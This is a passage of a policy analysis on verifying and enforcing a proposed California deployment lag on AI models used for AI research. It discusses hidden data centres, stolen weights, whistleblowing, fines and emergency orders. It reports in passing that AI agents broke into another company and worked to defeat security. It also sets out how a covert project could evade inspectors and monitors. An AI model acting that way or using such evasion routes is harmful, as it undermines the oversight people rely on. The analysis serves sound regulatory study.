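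| Power sensors | Completeness, for large or clearly undeclared uses | Tested on single chips | Can't show what an answer was for, and may not distinguish similar models |
| Classifiers that read prompts and outputs | Purpose | In use for other rules; unproven for this one | False alarms, disguised requests and loss of privacy |
| Classification of chip activity | Purpose, if the law bans a whole type of work such as training | Research stage | Permitted and forbidden inference can look the same |
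| Approved-model lists | Which model, by blocking the others | Not ready | The developer owns the chips and may lawfully run new models for some purposes |
| Tests for unexplained gains | None of the three directly | Tests exist; reliable forecasts don't | Gains have many possible causes |

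## Could a violation be hidden in a secret or foreign project?

A small secret project could probably escape detection. Inspectors have good ways to find a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, but nobody knows how to find a few dozen chips reliably. A few dozen are enough for some useful AI research. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions, and is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

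How hard it is to detect a hidden violation depends on who is hiding it. A law like SB 27 mainly concerns known AI companies, but a treaty also has to deal with governments, which are better at keeping secrets and can punish people who reveal them.

### Why AI research is harder to see than nuclear work

A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large industrial plants and leaves physical traces that inspectors know how to look for. Scher notes that in AI research, only the chips and the data centres that house them have a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. Satellites can't detect the other inputs, which are people, code, data and model weights.

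Researchers often measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. According to Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, eight H100s cost $200,000 to $300,000, and each uses about as much electricity as an average home. Few individuals would buy eight, but many companies and universities could, and the extra electricity use would not stand out.

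### How many chips does a new idea need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two openly released families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how much computation the experiments took and how fast the researchers' chips were. About half of the improvements needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. A cap on total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half.

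One of the 36 was the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors ran their experiments on one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Another nine improvements took almost no computation because they were mostly more efficient ways to do the same calculations, which could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The experiments for ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

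Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in their final papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. The study also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These omissions could make it underestimate how much computing power research needs. But researchers with only a few chips would probably use them more carefully than the researchers in the study did.

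The amount of hardware used to develop new ideas has also been growing by a factor of about 2.1 each year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s. Part of the growth may be due to researchers having more chips available, so it doesn't prove that new ideas need that many.

A bigger problem for a secret project is that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, and the most valuable ideas may give little benefit except at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed. At that scale, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other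 improvements in the published literature accounted for less than another tenfold.

Most of the remaining gain appears to come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. A transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million weights, so the conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations.

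The transformer is therefore evidence for both sides of the argument. A hidden laboratory could have invented it on one machine, but experiments on that machine would have shown only a small part of its value.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a different explanation for this pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. Researchers with few chips would have more reason to look for methods that help small ones, and might find more of them than the historical record suggests.

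### How large a data centre could stay hidden?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assesses how well different methods would find undeclared data centres of various sizes. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, so satellites can usually detect it. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. The paper cites a program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all the smaller ones.

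The table combines their findings with a rough estimate of how long each data centre would take to do a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size above which the draft treaty would ban training. The estimate assumes each chip averages 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second.

| H100 equivalents | Power | Visibility without deliberate concealment | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Satellites can usually detect it | 3 days |
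| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Looks like many commercial buildings | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | Nearly 10 months |
| 8 | About 0.01 megawatts | A single server | About 10 years |

A data centre that satellites would probably miss could therefore exceed the treaty's training limit in a month. It would be far less useful for matching the largest developers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, around the top of the range that Barnett gives for frontier models in 2025, would take 1,000 H100s about eight years.

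These limits will loosen as technology improves. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a building with the same power supply could do ten times as much computation after five years. Better training methods would also let a hidden project achieve more with the same amount of computation.

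Deliberate concealment makes data centres harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that without concealment, data centres can be detected reliably from about 10,000 H100s upwards. That estimate comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

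Inspectors could also look for hidden projects by tracing AI chips to their owners. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Many of those probably belong to small, lawful businesses, so a million is an upper limit on the number of chips someone could be hiding.

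New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors. IFP recommends that the US Commerce Department use chipmakers' sales information to keep a registry. Data centres also contain many other specialised parts, so Baker and colleagues suggest that information from the suppliers of those parts could help reveal hidden data centres.

### When the researchers are copies of a model

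A secret project still needs skilled people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work. If thirty specialists in training large models left their jobs within a few months and none would say where they had gone, an intelligence agency would want to investigate.

AI systems that could do the research on their own would make this much less useful. Suppose one server with eight chips could run 20 copies of a capable model around the clock. Together, the copies would work 3,360 hours a week, as many as 84 people working 40 hours each. Using them would avoid the job changes, house moves and absences from family that could come with recruiting those people.

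A secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can do the research, after which, Scher writes, it needs only chips. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI can't do the research yet, so monitoring experts should still help if a rule takes effect soon, but perhaps not for long.

Chips would still limit an automated project, because it would have to divide them between running the AI copies and running experiments. The 20 copies might propose hundreds of experiments a day, and a small project would soon have more than it could test.

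Automation makes monitoring easier in one way, because governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to following people around. But governments could monitor only the copies of those systems on machines they knew about.

### Open and stolen weights

A secret project could use an existing model as its AI researcher instead of training one. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and can't take them back afterwards. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly released models are about eight months behind the American frontier.

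Under a nine-month deployment lag, a secret project that used the best open model would have little advantage, because an American company could lawfully get about as much help from its own nine-month-old model. Under a shorter lag, the open model would be worse than the one the company could lawfully use.

A capability freeze would be more vulnerable. Suppose a law set the limit at the level of the best American model in April 2027. If open models stayed eight months behind, they would reach that level around December 2027. If foreign developers kept publishing better models, anyone willing to break the rule could download one above the limit. The freeze would need restrictions on publishing weights, and foreign governments would have to adopt them too.

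Stolen weights would give a secret project the newest models without delay. IFP says that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal weights and that AI companies can't currently stop them. This is a problem for a deployment lag, because a thief could use a copy immediately while the developer waited to use its new model for research.

Better security would therefore make a lag more effective. IFP wants the US government to help write security guidelines and build a highly secure data centre as a prototype. It cites estimates by RAND, a research organisation, of $37–50 million for a small demonstration and $277–345 million for a full-sized version. Each company covered by SB 27 spends much more than this on frontier research, over $1 billion a year.

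Security against outsiders would not prevent a company from copying its own model to undeclared machines, and a filed hash would not reveal the copies.

Scher mentions a more drastic precaution, preventing developers from building models that can do AI research. A treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require that the model score poorly on tests of research skill. This would leave less for a thief to steal, but it would also rule out many of the coding tools that companies now depend on.

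### Whistleblowers

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects, and both are available now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects as a result. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, and it also protects their anonymity and shields them from retaliation. If an AI law had a similar scheme and a company paid a $200 million fine, the person who reported the violation could receive $20–60 million.

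California's SB 53 might already give some protection to an employee who reports a secret breach. IFP notes that the law could protect people who reasonably believe that automated AI research is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would strengthen such protections.

Whistleblowing works best against projects that involve many people. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it within a year is about 64% if 50 people know and about 10% if five do. An automated project could need very few people, so whistleblowers and inspectors who track experts would both be less likely to expose it.

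Rewards based on fines would also fail if a government ran the project, since it would not fine itself. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### Intelligence and challenge inspections

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and look for unusual payments. Hiring specialists and renting chips cost money, so financial records might expose a project that had no data centre of its own. Satellite images and electricity records could help find larger sites, although a government could keep a site's power use out of those records by generating its own electricity.

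IFP recommends that American agencies set up a joint organisation to study China's AI industry, and that they learn where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them. It compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material. Since the 1970s, arms control treaties have accepted such spying as a means of verification and forbidden the parties to interfere with it.

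However, intelligence can be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons, but later searches found no stockpiles. AI research would be harder to assess because a lawful data centre and a secret one contain the same equipment.

A government could use a challenge inspection to test a suspicion before acting on it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this right, which suggests that governments are reluctant to openly accuse each other of cheating, though the right may still deter some violations. Scher proposes that an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted could approve searches for AI research.

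Inspectors at a suspected site would look for research records as well as chips. Researchers usually record their ideas and results because they need them later, so computers and notebooks could show what a project had been doing. Under a deployment lag, the inspectors would also have to show that the project had used a restricted model in its research.

### Checking large training runs for undeclared methods

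Even if nobody found the secret project, inspectors could limit how much it gained. Suppose a hidden team with 100 chips discovered a much better way to train models. To benefit fully, it would want to use the method in a large training run, but most of the world's large data centres would be under inspection. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code for large training runs and look for undeclared methods.

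The team would then have to choose between risking detection and using only its own chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the greatest gains appear at large scale, a team limited to 100 chips would lose most of the value of its discovery.

The check does not address training on the hidden chips themselves. It would offer less protection if the secret data centre were large, or if researchers found methods that made small models dangerous. Some improvements, such as a better choice of training data, might also be hard to recognise.

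It would work better for a treaty that banned new methods than for SB 27, because under SB 27 a company could say that one of its engineers had thought of the unfamiliar method. Inspectors could ask to see the experiments that led to the method, and a company would need to explain why its best ideas repeatedly came without any earlier experiments.

### Agreement between states

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft treaty therefore aims for worldwide participation.

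Article IX of the treaty, whose text appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, deals with verifying the ban on research. Each country would assign a domestic agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations, and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. An international body could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and monitor where people who had worked on forbidden topics lived and worked.

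The last of these would be a severe intrusion on people who might have done nothing wrong. The article lists all three only as possible methods, so the parties would still have to agree on which to use. In the 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and was unsure whether the methods would work. One fear is that the United States and China would each move a few chips and some of their best scientists into a secret project before inspections began.

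A ban could still reduce forbidden research without catching everyone. Most companies and investors avoid work that could send people to prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also covers only people and companies, and a government that had decided to cheat would not be deterred by its own criminal law.

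The United States and China have hardly begun to negotiate over AI. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House planned another meeting by November and a way for each country to warn the other about serious incidents. As of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

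IFP recommends using these talks to develop shared guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification methods each side would accept. It does not ask the two countries to restrict research yet. IFP thinks a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, because less intrusive methods are not ready.

Other countries would also have to take part, because American and Chinese companies both use chips abroad. According to IFP, the White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. An inspector who visited only data centres in China would have missed that run.

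### What an American law could reach

IFP thinks the United States may already be able to enforce a domestic rule without new technology, because companies fear legal action. Courts can order American companies to hand over documents and can authorise searches of their buildings. A law could also require these companies to declare the chips they rent abroad. But a US law could not give inspectors access to a foreign government's data centre or tell a Chinese company which models to use for research.

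Export controls and better security could still slow a foreign project by keeping it from getting advanced chips or stealing model weights. Only the federal government can run export controls and foreign intelligence, so if California passed SB 27 on its own, it would need federal help to look for a hidden project overseas.

A company covered by SB 27 would have little reason to build a secret data centre. It would have to pay for the chips, find staff who would keep quiet, and risk a much more obvious violation than a false entry in a log. A forbidden repair to a training run would need only a few chips, which the company would already have in a data centre that inspectors knew about.

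## What powers and penalties would enforcement need?

To enforce a deployment lag, an agency must learn of a breach, prove it, stop it before the lag ends, and impose a penalty larger than the company's gain. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, but none bars the use of a model for AI research. These laws mainly require developers to describe and manage risks, which gives regulators some information about internal use.

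### What regulators can already see

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, shows that its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" of its choosing, such a developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OES keeps the summaries confidential. A developer could file honest summaries without mentioning which model wrote its training code.

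SB 53 also requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives some voluntary promises legal force. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, breaking the promise could cost it up to $1 million. But a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop the wait, use a new model immediately, and tell the public after the 14 days had passed.

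New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes nearly the same duties. It also requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. New York will therefore have a list of developers, but not of the models they run internally. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

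Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They could make it harder for a company to misrepresent its safety practices, but the law doesn't require a deployment lag, so auditors can't enforce one.

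*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment similarly describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A law like SB 27 would be one such policy, but SB 53 was not designed to collect evidence of whether a company had obeyed a lag.

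Whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment is less certain. Pistillo treats the question as open, whereas *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* leans towards the view that it does. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a model built into such a system as if the company had placed it on the market. On this reading, the exemption for scientific research should not protect a company that uses AI to speed up commercial model development.

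Even if that reading is right, European regulators would learn little about systems that a developer uses only internally. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must write a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market. For an internal system, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

### Gaps in these laws

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, published in January 2026, identifies three problems that these laws share. It predates the Illinois law.

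The scope of the laws is often unclear. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on the results. A developer might give a new model to its twenty best researchers and argue that this was not extensive use, although they could do more to advance the next model than everyone else in the company.

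The laws also require checks only at fixed times, while internal models can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools throughout February. If the company judged each change to be minor, it would not have to update its disclosures before the next quarterly summary. Quarterly reporting would also be a weak check on a deployment lag, because a 60-day lag could begin and end between two reports.

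The third problem is that regulators often need some information before they can obtain more. The paper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 that would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. The department would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about, and outsiders have no sign that a model exists if it never leaves the company. The bill's ban on deployment also applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so it would not stop internal use.

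SB 27 would reduce this third problem, because its monthly reports would describe what each covered developer's frontier models can do. Regulators would still depend on each developer to list every model.

### SB 27's first eighteen months

As introduced on 7 December 2026, SB 27 would start the lag and the compute cap on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues call the bill's verification and enforcement too weak and too slow. They point out that it would not require independent verification of the monthly reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after those rules begin. Until then, companies would calculate their own compute shares, and the regulator would have no power to audit them.

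Some delay may be unavoidable, since most of the technical methods are not ready. But the bill could require companies to file hashes and keep logs from the first day.

The audits would cover compute reports, which give little evidence about a lag. Lifland and colleagues' summary mentions no independent check of the lag at any date.

Auditors arriving in October 2028 might still discover earlier breaches if the records survived. However, California law generally gives the state only one year to sue for a penalty set by statute. Unless SB 27 allows longer, a breach in April 2027 could be too old to punish by the time the first audit began.

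Only the attorney general could sue. OES would set the limits on research but would have to persuade the attorney general to enforce them, and a company that obeyed the lag could not use the bill to sue a competitor that ignored it. The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems willing to act. He is sponsoring the bill, and White reports that he has sued OpenAI over the July break-in and is monitoring developers' compliance with SB 53. But the break-in was easier to discover than a breach of the lag would be, because the agents attacked another company.

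### Fines and prison terms

Under SB 27, a court could order a company to stop a violation and fine it up to $1 million or a percentage of its global annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill leaves the percentage blank. The maximum fine would also depend on how the court counted violations. If a restricted model did 10,000 research jobs in one day, the maximum at $1 million per violation could be $1 million if the court counted them as one violation, or $10 billion if it counted each job separately.

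The legislature could well choose a low percentage. While considering SB 53, it cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It also replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with the confidential summaries that OES now receives.

SB 27 has no criminal penalties, but two federal proposals would introduce them. Representative Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, kill switches, containment systems or logging, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. As of 29 September 2026, Khanna had shared only a summary of the bill.

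The other proposal is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator was running. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or get around the pause or the ban. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company. The summary compares these punishments to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

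The threat of prison can deter an employee when a fine on the company would not, because the company can't serve the sentence for them. But a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and usually has to show that the accused knew what they were doing. An engineer who used a restricted model might not know when its weights had last changed. Very severe penalties can also be hard to use. Few prosecutors would try to dissolve a company with millions of customers because someone had used a restricted model to repair one training run.

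Khanna's proposed offence of disabling logs would be more practical for enforcing a deployment lag, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that someone had deliberately turned off a log, not what happened afterwards. A law could punish ordinary breaches of the lag with fines, and keep prison for people who destroy records or lie to inspectors.

### Would a fine outweigh a month's lead?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is greater than the value of breaking it:

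chance of detection × fine > value of the breach

Suppose a company has revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion a month. If having the best model a month before its competitors raised that month's revenue by 30%, the lead would be worth about $500 million, ignoring costs.

In the earlier example, a nine-month lag slowed the improvement of a company's models by about 20%. A company that secretly ignored the lag for four months would make as much progress as a compliant competitor would in five, giving it a one-month lead. Suppose the state has a 10% chance of detecting and proving this, and a court treats the four months as a single violation lasting 120 days.

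| Maximum fine per day | Total over 120 days | Expected penalty with a 10% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $120 million | $12 million | Not possible |
| 0.1% of revenue ($20 million) | $2.4 billion | $240 million | 21% |
| 0.5% of revenue ($100 million) | $12 billion | $1.2 billion | 4% |
| 1% of revenue ($200 million) | $24 billion | $2.4 billion | 2% |

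If the fine were $1 million a day, the company would profit from the breach even if it knew the state would catch it. With a 10% chance of detection, the daily fine would have to exceed about 0.21% of annual revenue to make the breach unprofitable. The percentage that SB 27 leaves blank therefore matters far more than the $1 million figure. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of this company's revenue.

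Short breaches need a higher daily fine than long ones. Suppose a training run on 10,000 chips has stalled, each chip costs $2 an hour, and a restricted model helps engineers find the fault three days sooner. The company saves $1.44 million. If the chance of detection is only 1%, the fine must exceed $144 million to outweigh that saving. That is 0.72% of annual revenue for a single day's violation, more than three times the daily rate that would deter the four-month breach.

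All of these numbers are guesses, and the value of a lead is the hardest to estimate. A company that thought a month's lead could decide who builds superintelligence first might accept any fine it could survive. But the calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation and the risk that one of its engineers would report it.

Relying on a high maximum fine assumes that courts would impose it. A judge might hesitate to fine a company $24 billion, more than it earns in a year, and appeals could delay payment for years. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine does, without requiring a judge to approve such a large fine, so earlier audits and rewards for whistleblowers could deter violations more than a higher maximum would.

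Penalties could also deter a breach by taking away the lead a company gains from it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests that regulators could stop a company from releasing models until it showed that its internal use complied with the law. With a 50% chance of detection, a two-month ban on releases would cancel the expected benefit of a one-month lead. With a 10% chance, the ban would have to last ten months, and it would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. The paper also suggests making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent how the company uses its models.

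### Inspectors, records and staff

An agency enforcing a lag would need the power to enter a developer's offices and data centres and to demand records without proving that something was wrong. The attorney general can investigate a company he suspects, but a breach of a lag may never arouse suspicion. Routine inspections would avoid this problem. The power should also cover rented data centres and contractors, or a developer could move the work outside the agency's reach.

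The agency would need specialists to interpret what it collected. If SB 27 covered five developers and each required a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the state would need 30 specialists. At $400,000 each, they would cost $12 million a year. The five companies would together spend at least $5 billion a year on frontier research, so a fee of about 0.24% of that spending would cover the specialists' pay.

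Finding 30 suitable people could be harder than paying them, because the field is small. By the time the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 appeared in November 2026, one of the specialists who worked on it had moved to OES, but another had joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI. OES could hire outside auditors for some of the work, though it would still need enough expertise to judge their findings.

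Developers would also have to be required to preserve their logs from the day the lag began. SB 53 has a narrower requirement, that a developer who removes sensitive passages from a document it must publish under the act keep the full text for five years. A lag law would have to cover research records, including which model did each job and the history of changes to the training code.

Storage would cost little. If a developer's agents wrote a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, keeping all of that text from 1 April 2027 to 1 October 2028 would take about 2,200 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, the bill would reach about $44,000 a month by the end. Recording everything the agents read would cost more, but much of that material repeats, so developers could compress it.

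The law would also have to say what happens when records are missing. SB 53's rules on retaliation against whistleblowers offer an example. An employee only has to show that reporting a danger probably contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Under a similar rule for a lag, once the state showed that a restricted model had run on machines reserved for research, the developer would have to prove that the use was lawful. This would make disputes about purpose much easier to handle, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence. But logs also go missing by accident, so a gap in the records alone should not shift the burden of proof.

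### Stopping a use while the parties argue

Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to enforce a short lag. In the earlier example of a 90-day lag, the engineer uses the restricted model on 20 May and the lag ends on 8 June. Even if an inspector discovered the use immediately, a court would have only 19 days to order the company to stop. After that, the company could lawfully use the model, and the state could only seek a fine.

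Several proposals would let a government act quickly against a dangerous model. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished federal draft, last edited on 29 September 2026, that would let one federal court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days. A LinkedIn post linked the draft to Anthropic, but Rijo could not confirm who wrote the draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give the federal government a similar power. In California, AB 1 has a section on emergency shutdown, according to Mowshowitz, and KTVU reports that a separate package of bills would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

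These powers would be poorly suited to enforcing a deployment lag. The federal court could suspend a model only if it seemed to be on the verge of causing mass harm, and a model debugging a training program would rarely meet that test. Suspending the whole model would also be too broad, because SB 27 allows the developer to keep selling it to customers.

A lag law would need a narrower order that blocked only the researchers' access to the model and required the company to preserve its records. SB 53's whistleblower rules again offer a template. Under them, a court must grant suitable temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The same standard would let the attorney general stop a suspected breach within days, before the case is fully argued.

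A mistaken order would probably do limited damage. In the worked example, a company whose researchers had to use nine-month-old models for two weeks would lose about three days of progress. The damage could be greater if the order interrupted a large training run at a bad moment, and an agency could harm a company by repeatedly obtaining orders on weak evidence. Holding a prompt hearing and having each order expire unless a judge renewed it would reduce both risks.

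## What must lawmakers show before passing such a law?

Lawmakers who want to restrict the AI systems used in AI research must persuade their colleagues and the public that the danger justifies doing so. The law must then survive challenges in court. American courts demand much stronger evidence for a law that targets speech than for one that regulates how a company uses its machines.

### The case for waiting

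In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier AI. He objected that it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and capabilities were heading, and he convened a group of researchers to provide one. The state's next attempt, SB 53, was narrower. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the legislature, while considering the bill, limited some kinds of reportable safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

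Rules written before the evidence is available can regulate the wrong thing and be hard to repeal. SB 1047 would have selected models mainly by the size and cost of their training runs, just as companies were starting to get large gains from reasoning models. A deployment lag could be a similar mistake. Its supporters can show that companies use AI heavily in research, but nobody has measured whether using a six-month-old model instead of a new one makes a catastrophe less likely, and the lag would delay useful technology either way.

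People who want policy to follow evidence may still want governments to act. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) recommends policies that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers who test their models.

### Harm that may come too late to measure

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof favours action on risks that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can choose what to disclose. The paper compares this to the tobacco industry, which spent decades calling for more research. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that even a company that cooperates can limit what is disclosed.

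Governments usually regulate after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which the United States created in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that this approach may fail for AI, because people might not be able to recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than they are.

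AI could also change a lot while a legislature deliberates. IFP cites data suggesting that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow about 11-fold during a two-year legislative process.

An argument based on the size of a possible catastrophe can justify almost anything. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a restriction, the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change. Someone who thought a slowdown would help a reckless foreign competitor could use the same calculation to oppose the restriction. Lawmakers therefore need some evidence of how the harm would happen and why this rule would prevent it.

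That evidence doesn't have to be a count of past injuries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's researchers produced after the veto, draws on historical analysis, modelling and simulation as well as empirical research. By that standard, the July break-in, METR's measurements and forecasts of a runaway loop all count, though the reliability of the forecasts depends on their assumptions.

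### Powers that depend on a finding

A legislature can also pass a law now but have its restrictions take effect only if an agency finds that a defined danger has appeared. IFP favours a version of this. IFP examined the July 2026 statement by AI company employees and found empirical support for the claim that companies are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research. But it thought the claims that this would be dangerous, and that slowing down would help, rested more on qualitative arguments.

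IFP proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and chips to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

IFP's 23 recommendations would prepare for such a system, but none would impose a lag now. They include legal requirements for transparency about the risks of automated AI research and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. IFP argues that without preparation, a frightened public might demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

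IFP also gives five criteria for choosing policies in the near term. A policy should focus on serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and bring benefits even if the danger proves small. It should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that governments are likely to misuse.

IFP published these criteria before SB 27 existed, but they are useful for assessing the bill. The monthly reports do well because the information would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. The deployment lag satisfies the second criterion because it lets customers use new models immediately. It does worse on the third because, if the danger never appeared, the lag would have delayed progress for little benefit.

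### California's November 2026 report

Newsom's position changed considerably in the two years after the veto. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he issued in September, cites AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November. The agency had consulted four outside experts and OES, the emergency services office that would administer SB 27.

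*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the summary defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

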